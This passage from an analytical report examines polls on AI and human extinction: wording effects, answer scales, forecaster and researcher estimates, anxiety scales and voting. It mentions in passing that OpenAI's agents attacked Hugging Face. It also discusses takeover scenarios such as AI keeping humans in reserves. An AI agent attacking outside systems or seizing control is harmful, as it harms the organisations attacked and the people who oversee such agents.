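| Stronger social biases | 37% | 28% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Extinction comes last by a wide margin. Twice as many people were very concerned about social bias, the least worrying of the fifteen other effects. This ranking can be rational, because deepfakes already exist and many people consider extinction a remote possibility. How concerned someone is about an outcome presumably depends on its probability as well as how bad it would be. But a probability of 5% or 10%, like Carlsmith's for disempowerment, would be enough to justify more concern about extinction than about almost anything else on the list. People who think extinction is even moderately likely would need some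 other reason to worry more about deepfakes.

Two of the more worrying items relate to the arguments about confinement. Three-quarters of respondents were concerned about AI making surveillance states more powerful, as much simpler software did on a modest scale in Xinjiang. Four in five were concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions. Such a decline fits the early stages of gradual disempowerment quite well, although most respondents were probably thinking of something more ordinary, such as a computer turning down a loan.

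People are even more pessimistic about jobs. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more. In March 2026, 70% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected fewer job opportunities. A few days later, YouGov asked about the total number of jobs, and 64% expected it to fall. These three results vary much less than the results about extinction, perhaps because people have a clearer idea of what losing jobs would involve.

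In the spring of 2026, 36% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, almost the same as the 35% in July 2023. That is lower than the 45% of all adults who were concerned about AI ending the human race. Extinction would also end everyone's job, so people who say they are concerned about it may be expressing a view about the world more than a worry about themselves.

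CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone who fears extinction may therefore be worried about AI in general, without thinking of any particular argument about misaligned systems.

In Clearer Thinking's study, people were significantly less worried about the suffering of AI systems than about any of the other 15 issues. Clearer Thinking suggested that many people find conscious AI implausible or don't think an AI's suffering would matter morally.

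AI also ranks behind older threats to human survival. When YouGov asked in 2023 how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do it, 67% said the same of a world war and 62% of an act of God. The figure for AI was 44%, compared with 36% for a worldwide inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

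Many people in the 2023 poll thought that several of these causes would each probably wipe out humanity. Those predictions are hard to reconcile, because humanity can go extinct only once. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes that YouGov listed, so some of the concern about AI may come from people who are worried about nearly everything. But 17% were not concerned about any of the nine.

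### Fear of being ruled by AI

Most of these polls treat the end of humanity as a single outcome, and none of the questions above is about whether people expect AI to keep humans in camps, reserves or zoos. Someone who expects Kokotajlo's zoo might tell Public First that AI will destroy humanity, because nearly everyone would be dead, but tell YouGov that she isn't concerned about the end of the human race, because some people would still be alive.

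At least one pollster has asked about something closer to subjugation. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans" (*People worry AI could dominate humans*, 2025). About 21% were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, a total of 69%. A quarter were not concerned at all, and 5% were unfamiliar with the subject.

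A month earlier, YouGov had found 43% concerned about AI ending the human race, 26 points fewer than Verasight found for AI rule. Many more people may fear AI rule than extinction, since domination is a broader outcome that could happen in many ways, and some people may think it has already begun with their phones. The answer options may also explain some of the difference, because Verasight offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people who were not concerned, while YouGov offered two of each. Separating the two effects would require asking the same people about both outcomes on the same scale.

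If fear of domination is more common than fear of extinction, the reason may be that a person can expect an AI takeover without expecting to die from it.

### Outside the United States

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry also grew in Britain in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI. Americans may still be more worried than most. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, 50% of Americans were more concerned, about the same as in Italy and well above the median of 34%. In South Korea, where people also use a lot of advanced technology, the figure was only 16%. Pew's question was about daily life, so South Koreans may be relaxed about chatbots but afraid of extinction, as frequent users in the United States were in 2023.

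## How wording and answer scales change the results

Polls can count a person with one settled opinion about AI and extinction as worried or unworried, depending on the question. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will ever kill everyone and a 1% chance that it will do so within ten years. She thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of human extinction. The table shows how she might honestly answer six questions that pollsters have asked. The last two come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023.

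| Question | Her answer | Headline figure | Does it include her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Somewhat concerned | 73% | Yes |
| Public First: risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity | Moderate | 63% | Yes |
| YouGov, 2026: concern that AI will end the human race | Somewhat concerned | 45% | Yes |
| The Argument: whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Not likely | 27% | No |
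| Rethink Priorities: extinction from AI within ten years | Slightly likely | 9% | No |
| Rethink Priorities: the most likely cause of extinction | Nuclear war | 4% | No |

If every American shared her view, the first three polls would report 100% and the other three 0%. Americans' views vary, but two polls that find 27% and 73% may both have measured the same public correctly.

### Concern, likelihood and "could"

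Rethink Priorities pointed out that when people are asked how "concerned" they are, they may report how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction has almost no chance of happening can still choose "very concerned" because it would be so bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 28% of adults worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI.

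Whether a question asks about concern or likelihood may matter less than it seems. In a YouGov poll from the same month, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Both questions offered "somewhat" as an answer, which lets people express a mild suspicion.

The verb probably matters more. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording includes remote possibilities and threats that people would survive, so someone who is sure humanity will survive can still be concerned. The 27% in The Argument's poll went much further and called extinction likely. Jain presented that poll under a headline about voters who think AI "could end humanity", which is weaker than what those voters said.

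A threat to survival also covers more outcomes than extinction does, such as a war that kills half of humanity or a takeover that leaves some people alive in a reserve.

Time limits make a large difference. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov got 44% when it set no time limit, so its respondents could include the very distant future. Part of the difference between 22% and 44% may come from the answer scale, since YouGov's "somewhat likely" sounds weaker than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely". YouGov compared time limits more directly by asking the same people about the end of humanity from any cause over different periods. It found that 18% thought this at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

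The way a poll describes AI may also change the answers. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something hostile, but the two polls also used different answer options and different kinds of samples, so the description may account for only part of the gap.

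Some of the difference between 27% and 73% may also reflect a real change in opinion. The Argument finished its poll in early June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that week, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. No pollster repeated The Argument's question with a similar sample in September, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the news explains.

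### Adding up the answers

Politico got its 63% by adding the 26% who called the risk moderate to the 37% who gave a stronger answer. It could have reported only the 37%, or the 83% who did not think destruction was almost certain. All three figures are accurate, but they would leave readers with very different impressions.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* correctly described the result as at least a "moderate risk". A line under the headline in The Express Tribune said about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", although only 26% had chosen that answer. Landymore (2026) titled a report on the same poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the poll had asked people to judge a risk, not to say how they felt.

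Small changes to answer labels have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) said respondents to a YouGov poll were "concerned" or "very concerned", but the first of those options was actually "somewhat concerned". 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to reduce extinction risks, so the error made its own cause look more popular.

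People also take hints from the range of answers offered. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. On a scale from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. On a scale that started at "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was normal and placed themselves around it. The scale may influence answers about human extinction from AI even more, because people know much less about the chance of extinction than about how much television they watch.

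### YouGov's test in April 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that the preceding questions had pushed people towards concern. One was about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and another, about pausing AI research, quoted an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

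YouGov then surveyed 1,000 adult citizens and changed several things at once:

- It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions on extinction.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within various periods, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.
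- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who called it impossible.

This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was again 46%. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on one frightening introduction. Wording could still matter, because YouGov changed everything at once and some of the changes may have cancelled out. Removing the open letter's warning should have lowered concern, while asking people to think about the end of humanity first might have raised it.

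The second poll also put the 46% in proportion:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Worldwide inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

When YouGov asked about the end of humanity before mentioning any cause, only 43% were concerned. That is odd, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity fears that humanity will end. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people made about Linda the bank teller. People may also have reported how they felt about nuclear weapons without thinking much about extinction. The same could be true of AI, in which case some of the 46% were mostly expressing unease about the technology.

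In the same poll, YouGov tested three versions of the question about a six-month pause, showing each to a random third of the sample. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with only the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. With about 333 people per version, chance could produce a difference of 7 points, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

But the earlier poll had found 69% support with the same wording that now got 61%. The letter was more recent news then, and the preceding questions were different. One or both of these differences seem to have mattered at least as much as the arguments in the question.

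### Choosing one cause instead of rating nine

Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI. AI came last of the five specific threats offered, behind a pandemic, at 8%, and an asteroid.

YouGov's 46% and Rethink Priorities' 4% are compatible because YouGov let people say they were concerned about as many causes as they liked, while Rethink Priorities made each person choose one. A threat that almost everyone ranked second would have scored close to zero in the Rethink Priorities poll. Quoted alone, the 46% makes AI look like a leading public fear, and the 4% makes it look like an eccentric one. The ranking is more useful, because both polls put AI behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

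### Very small probabilities

Asking for a number avoids vague words such as "moderate" but causes other problems. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in the 1990s that some people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Suppose 80% of a sample think the chance of extinction is 1%, and the other 20% have no idea and write 50%. The average is then 10.8%, although nobody in the sample believes the chance is close to that. The median, the answer of the person in the middle, is still 1%.

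People also round their answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to write 0.01%, but will often write 0%, which rules extinction out, or 1%, which is a hundred times their real estimate. In a later Rethink Priorities survey, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A news story could accurately report either as the typical answer.

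Rounding affects experts' answers too. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median chance that future AI would cause extinction or something similar was 5%. A separate group gave a median of 10% for the chance that humans' failure to control AI would cause the same outcome, even though this is only one way AI could cause it. Many answers may have been exactly 5% or 10%, so a slightly different mix of people could have moved the median from one to the other.

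The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, found the largest known effect of answer format on estimates of extinction. When it asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of low-probability events and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

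The institute changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which. One argued that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so they think of smaller numbers when they see "1 in". Another thought the examples mattered more, and suggested testing this by giving one group percentages with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and another group odds with examples of common ones, such as a coin flip.

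Most of these graduates cannot have had a firm estimate in mind before the survey. Rethink Priorities uses the term "pseudo-opinions" for answers that people give because somebody asked. Someone with a vague sense that extinction is possible but unlikely could answer 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on another.

### The persuasion tournament

The 5% was a comparison figure for the institute's main project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

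| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages (median) | 5% | 2% |

The graduates' answers were close to the experts', but this agreement means little because the graduates' answers moved so far when the question changed. The experts were about eight times more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments.

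Besides their expertise, the groups differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruist meetup. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

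The two groups' records so far do not show which is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they had done about equally well. More questions will resolve by 2030. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope to learn from those questions whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, though that would still be indirect evidence about 2100.

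The institute tested the odds format only on the public. One of its employees, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than 750,000-fold could still matter. If answering in odds lowered the experts' estimates a thousandfold, their 3% for AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

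### One question for researchers, an audience and machines

In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two later studies have used almost the same question. It has no time limit and combines extinction with survival under AI rule, so none of the answers is an estimate of extinction alone.

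| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, beforehand | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| The same audience afterwards | 89 | 60–80% | 56.9% |
| Language models, November 2026 | 241 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. If eight people say 5% and two say 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so summarizing them as "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" leaves out how widely they disagreed, as does giving only the mean.

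The survey shows what AI researchers who publish and chose to respond believe. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 edition took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Building AI systems is also different from studying how they might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried may also be more inclined to study them.

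The Harvard figures come from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

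Most of the change came from people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend.

The audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arrived far more worried than the researchers. Kestin and Soares also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some of the ways a disaster might be avoided.

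The answer scale may have raised the estimates further. People chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%", which covered both 4% and one in a million. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", and there was no option for people who didn't know. People with no idea may therefore have chosen the middle range, which was the median answer before the talk.

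The study shows that a talk can change what people say about extinction within an hour or so, but not whether the change lasted. It had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they felt that was expected of them at the event. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which he and Kestin disclosed along with most of these limits.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question word for word, five times each. Estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers'. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest.

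The 241 answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same writing, which may include the survey itself and news stories about it. In their explanations, 18% referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concluded that the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train them to respond. The study is therefore useful for learning what a chatbot is likely to tell somebody who asks about extinction, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence about the risk. People who consult a chatbot before answering a poll may also start to answer 10%.

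### Who answers, and how carefully

Most polls in this debate use opt-in panels, which exclude people without internet access. People who are comfortable online may view AI differently from those who aren't. Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha found a bias of this kind in Britain, where online surveys gave much higher estimates of problem gambling than in-person surveys.

A *probability-based* panel reduces this problem by inviting people at random, for example from a list of postal addresses. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to survey 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. The responses still need weighting, which makes estimates less precise. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), weighting its survey of 1,330 people in February and March multiplied the variance of its estimates by 1.68. The margin of error was therefore 3.5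 points instead of the 2.7 that a simple random sample of that size would give. The margin of error covers only chance, so it excludes any bias from who joined the panel.

Some respondents are careless. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* surveyed 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its authors admitted that some participants hadn't taken all the questions seriously and had contradicted themselves, and they didn't consider the 24% in their title very meaningful. *Public opinion about existential risk* dropped people who gave a probability above 100%. Rethink Priorities, which also used Prolific, included questions to catch inattentive respondents.

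Some respondents answer dishonestly or at random to collect their payment. In an opt-in survey that Pew Research Center ran in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 64. Young people may really be more worried, but some of that gap could come from careless answers. Such answers distort small figures most. If 5% of a sample answer yes or no at random, about 2.5% of the sample will say yes even when nobody believes the statement.

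People may also hide their views for fear of seeming naive or unhinged. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own fear, or people may be bad at guessing what others believe.

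### Agreeable respondents and interested sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably expect both, so this doesn't prove acquiescence. But it shows why a majority that agrees with one statement may not have rejected its opposite.

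In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives issued the best-known statement about AI and extinction, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed. To disagree, a respondent had to say that preventing extinction shouldn't be a priority, an unattractive position even for someone who thinks the risk is tiny. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, so the agree-or-disagree format does not guarantee a majority.

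Sponsors also choose which questions a pollster asks. The Future of Life Institute, which wants restrictions on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree with that, so the result doesn't show what people think will happen. An AI company could get a reassuring figure by asking about AI developed with proper safeguards. A sponsor's interest doesn't by itself make the answer wrong, but it is a reason to read the question closely.

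### Rewriting a weak question

In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked whether they believed that in the next few years AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave the examples of developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or blackmailing users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

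It is hard to know what the 63% believe. "Could" requires only that something be possible, and "the next few years" might mean two or ten. The examples include both mass killing and blackmail, so a person who expects only blackmail has to say yes. They also mix harm by people who use AI with harm by AI itself. The only other answers are no and unsure, so a yes can mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

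A pollster who wanted to know whether people expect AI to cause extinction could ask this instead:

> How likely or unlikely do you think it is that each of these will happen by the end of 2050?
>
> - People use AI to make a weapon that kills at least a million people.
> - AI systems take permanent control of the world, and some people survive.
> - AI causes the death of every human being.
>
> *Answers for each:* almost certain; about 1 in 2; about 1 in 10; about 1 in 100; about 1 in 1,000; 1 in a million or less; don't know.

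This version has a date and a separate line for each outcome, and it asks what will happen. People with no idea can choose "Don't know" instead of 1 in 2. The word "about" helps people who round, because someone with 10% in mind doesn't have to decide which side of a boundary that falls on. The pollster could show the three events in random order and reverse the order of the answer options for half the sample, as AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) did in a survey of how closely people follow various topics.

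The rewrite is also biased. Four of its six numerical answers are 10% or lower, which Schwarz's television study suggests would pull estimates down, just as the Harvard scale may have pushed them up. Because no scale is neutral, the pollster should randomly assign respondents to different scales, perhaps this list, the same list in percentages, the Harvard ranges and a blank space for a number. Dividing 2,000 people into four groups leaves 500 in each, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That is too imprecise to detect small effects of format, but precise enough to easily detect one as large as the difference between 16% and 38% in the television study.

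## Whether stated fear shows in feelings, votes and behaviour

Even a well-worded poll measures only what people say. Someone who says she is worried about extinction may lose sleep over it or hardly think about it outside the survey. "Anxiety about AI" can mean at least four things, and each needs separate evidence.

| What "anxiety" may mean | What would count as evidence | What would not be enough |
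|---|---|---|
| A stated worry | An answer to a concern question | A guess at the probability |
| A recurring distress | Worry that keeps coming back and disturbs sleep, work or relationships | Answering "very concerned" once |
| A political priority | Ranking AI above other issues, or choosing a candidate because of it | Agreeing that AI should slow down |
| A change in behaviour | Doing something costly because of the fear, such as leaving a job or joining a protest | Doing the same thing for another reason |

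People's stated fear, feelings and actions don't always match. Someone can campaign against AI for years without losing sleep over it, while distress may leave someone else too exhausted to vote. The polls on extinction mostly measure stated worry. Rethink Priorities came a little closer to measuring distress when it asked about worry in daily life, but its 28% figure covered worry about any negative effect of AI, not only extinction.

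### Distress

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, treats AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen problems a person already has. AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The review divides it into five kinds: fear of failing to keep up with the technology, of losing a job or role, of systems nobody can explain or control, of machines that seem human, and of a catastrophic future, which is the only kind about human survival.

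Jo advises clinicians to tell distress from ordinary concern by asking whether the fear is persistent and out of proportion to the threat, and whether the patient avoids work, news or company because of it. Jo also advises them to look for lost sleep, worse performance at work, withdrawal from other people and suicidal thoughts. Clinicians may find it hard to judge whether the fear is out of proportion, because informed people disagree so widely about the risk, but they can establish much more easily whether a patient has stopped sleeping.

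Jo found little evidence that AI causes psychiatric symptoms. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, stress about technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. The study used a general measure of technology stress. It also surveyed people only once, so the link may exist because anxious people find technology more stressful.

Researchers often measure AI anxiety with a scale by Wang and Wang, in which people rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. None of the statements is about extinction. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, which used the scale on music students, eight are about learning to use AI and six about losing jobs to it. Another four are about "sociotechnical blindness" (fears that AI will be misused, malfunction or become autonomous), and three are about "AI configuration" (finding humanlike machines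 frightening).

Two-thirds of the scale therefore concerns learning and jobs. Suppose a programmer is terrified of an AI takeover but enjoys using AI and feels secure at work. If she gives the lowest rating to every item on learning and jobs and the highest to the other seven, she scores 63 out of 147. An accountant who dreads learning to use AI and expects to lose his job to it, but has no other fears about AI, would give the opposite ratings and score 105. A researcher who looked only at totals would call the accountant far more anxious.

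Some newer scales include existential fears. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* describes Li and Huang's scale, which has eight parts, one of them on existential risk. They tested it on 494 questionnaires, mainly to check that the eight parts were distinct, so the results don't establish how many people in the wider public have the fear.

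Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, combined existing scales into 63 statements and put them to 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. Three statements were about "cybernetic revolt", meaning AI that acts on its own or dominates people. People who used AI had higher general anxiety about it than people who didn't, though the differences were small, at most about 0.3 of a standard deviation. This fits YouGov's 2023 finding that frequent users worried more about extinction. The analysis of what predicted general anxiety about AI included fear of surveillance and fear of losing a job but not fear of a revolt, so it can't show how much fear of a revolt contributes.

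In a study from Saudi Arabia, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of 300 people had anxiety about death in connection with AI and 93% feared condemnation. They warned policymakers of a "psychiatric pandemic".

The evidence is much too weak to support that. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and surveyed them in English. They excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, which probably ruled out some of the people most prone to distress. They took 13 yes-or-no statements from a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," and added "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each. None of the 13 statements mentions human extinction, and it is hard to know what someone means by agreeing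 that she feels condemned in terms of recent AI development.

Many of the answers contradict one another. In the Saudi sample, 271 of the 300 people agreed that thoughts of death made them anxious, and 115 agreed that they were not anxious about death because they were prepared for it. At least 86 people must have agreed with both. The 96% includes everyone who gave an anxious answer to either statement. The published tables are also inconsistent, since the answers to the 13 statements imply an average score of 9.6, but the age-group averages imply 8.8.

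The 143 people who said they weren't aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT had an average anxiety score of 8.62, almost the same as the 8.65 among people who had tried it. Alkhalifah and colleagues would have needed a second group, answering the same statements without the words about AI, to find out whether AI added to people's anxiety. Without that group, the study may have measured how people feel about death, guilt and fate in general, or how they cope with a confusing form.

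Some people are surely in distress about extinction, but neither these studies nor a poll in which 18% are "very concerned" can show how many.

### Priority

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters measured both salience and belief. Jain reported that 27% of the voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

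About 2% of voters expected extinction and also made AI a top issue (the 27% minus the 25%). That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about one in 18 named AI, or 4% of all voters. Rounding makes both fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

The poll's headline, which used "don't care" for the 25%, is unfair because a voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, would be in that group. Still, a person who really expected everyone to die, and thought politicians could prevent it, would have a strong reason to rank AI first.

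One explanation is that the belief is shallow. Many of the 25% may have given what Rethink Priorities calls pseudo-opinions, which are unlikely to guide a vote. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it.

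Voters may also believe in the danger but think it is decades away. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, more than twice as many people considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. Someone who expects it that late might reasonably vote based on this year's food prices, though they might also want the government to start working on the risk early.

Others may feel helpless. A voter who thinks China will build superintelligence if America doesn't may see no point in voting on the issue. If helplessness were the main reason people don't act on their fear, many of the 25% would probably be distressed but do nothing, but the scales are too poor to check this.

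Voters also can't easily base their choice on an issue if the candidates don't differ on it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence only in September, three months after the poll. The Argument's figures alone fit all four explanations, but a pollster could separate them by asking people who expect extinction when they think it will happen, whether any government could stop it, and which of two otherwise identical candidates they would choose if one wanted to ban superintelligence.

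The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 partly tested whether stated fear shows in votes. In the exit poll, voters' most important issue was the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). AI came up as a more local issue, through the data centres that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

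This somewhat supports the idea that voters had lacked a choice, because many took AI into account once candidates gave them something definite to vote on. But over half of voters can call an issue a "major factor" even if almost none rank it first. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican.

A vote against data centres is weaker evidence of fear of extinction, because it doesn't show whether the voter was worried about superintelligence or the local water supply. Earlier polling by CBS News found that scepticism about data centres came from their perceived effects on the environment and on local resources. People who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose data centres, so a general dislike of AI probably contributed.

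### Behaviour before the outages

The clearest cases of people acting on this fear come from inside the AI industry. Coxon left a well-paid job before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He also told the BBC that some colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at property in the countryside, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This is one man's account, but buying a remote house would be expensive, and these colleagues know the technology well.

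The unsigned blog post argues that the general public has done almost nothing. Its main evidence is a march of about 300 people through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The post also notes that Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries did not include AI among its 16 subjects.

The protest is decent evidence that very few people felt strongly enough to march that winter. But SmarterArticles also claims that belief rose after the September warnings while behaviour did not change, and a march held six months earlier can't show that. Gallup's list reflects what Gallup chose to ask. The fact that worried people keep using chatbots doesn't prove much either. One person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on the risk of extinction. Someone who fears climate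 change may still drive to work for much the same reason.

### The outages and panic buying of November 2026

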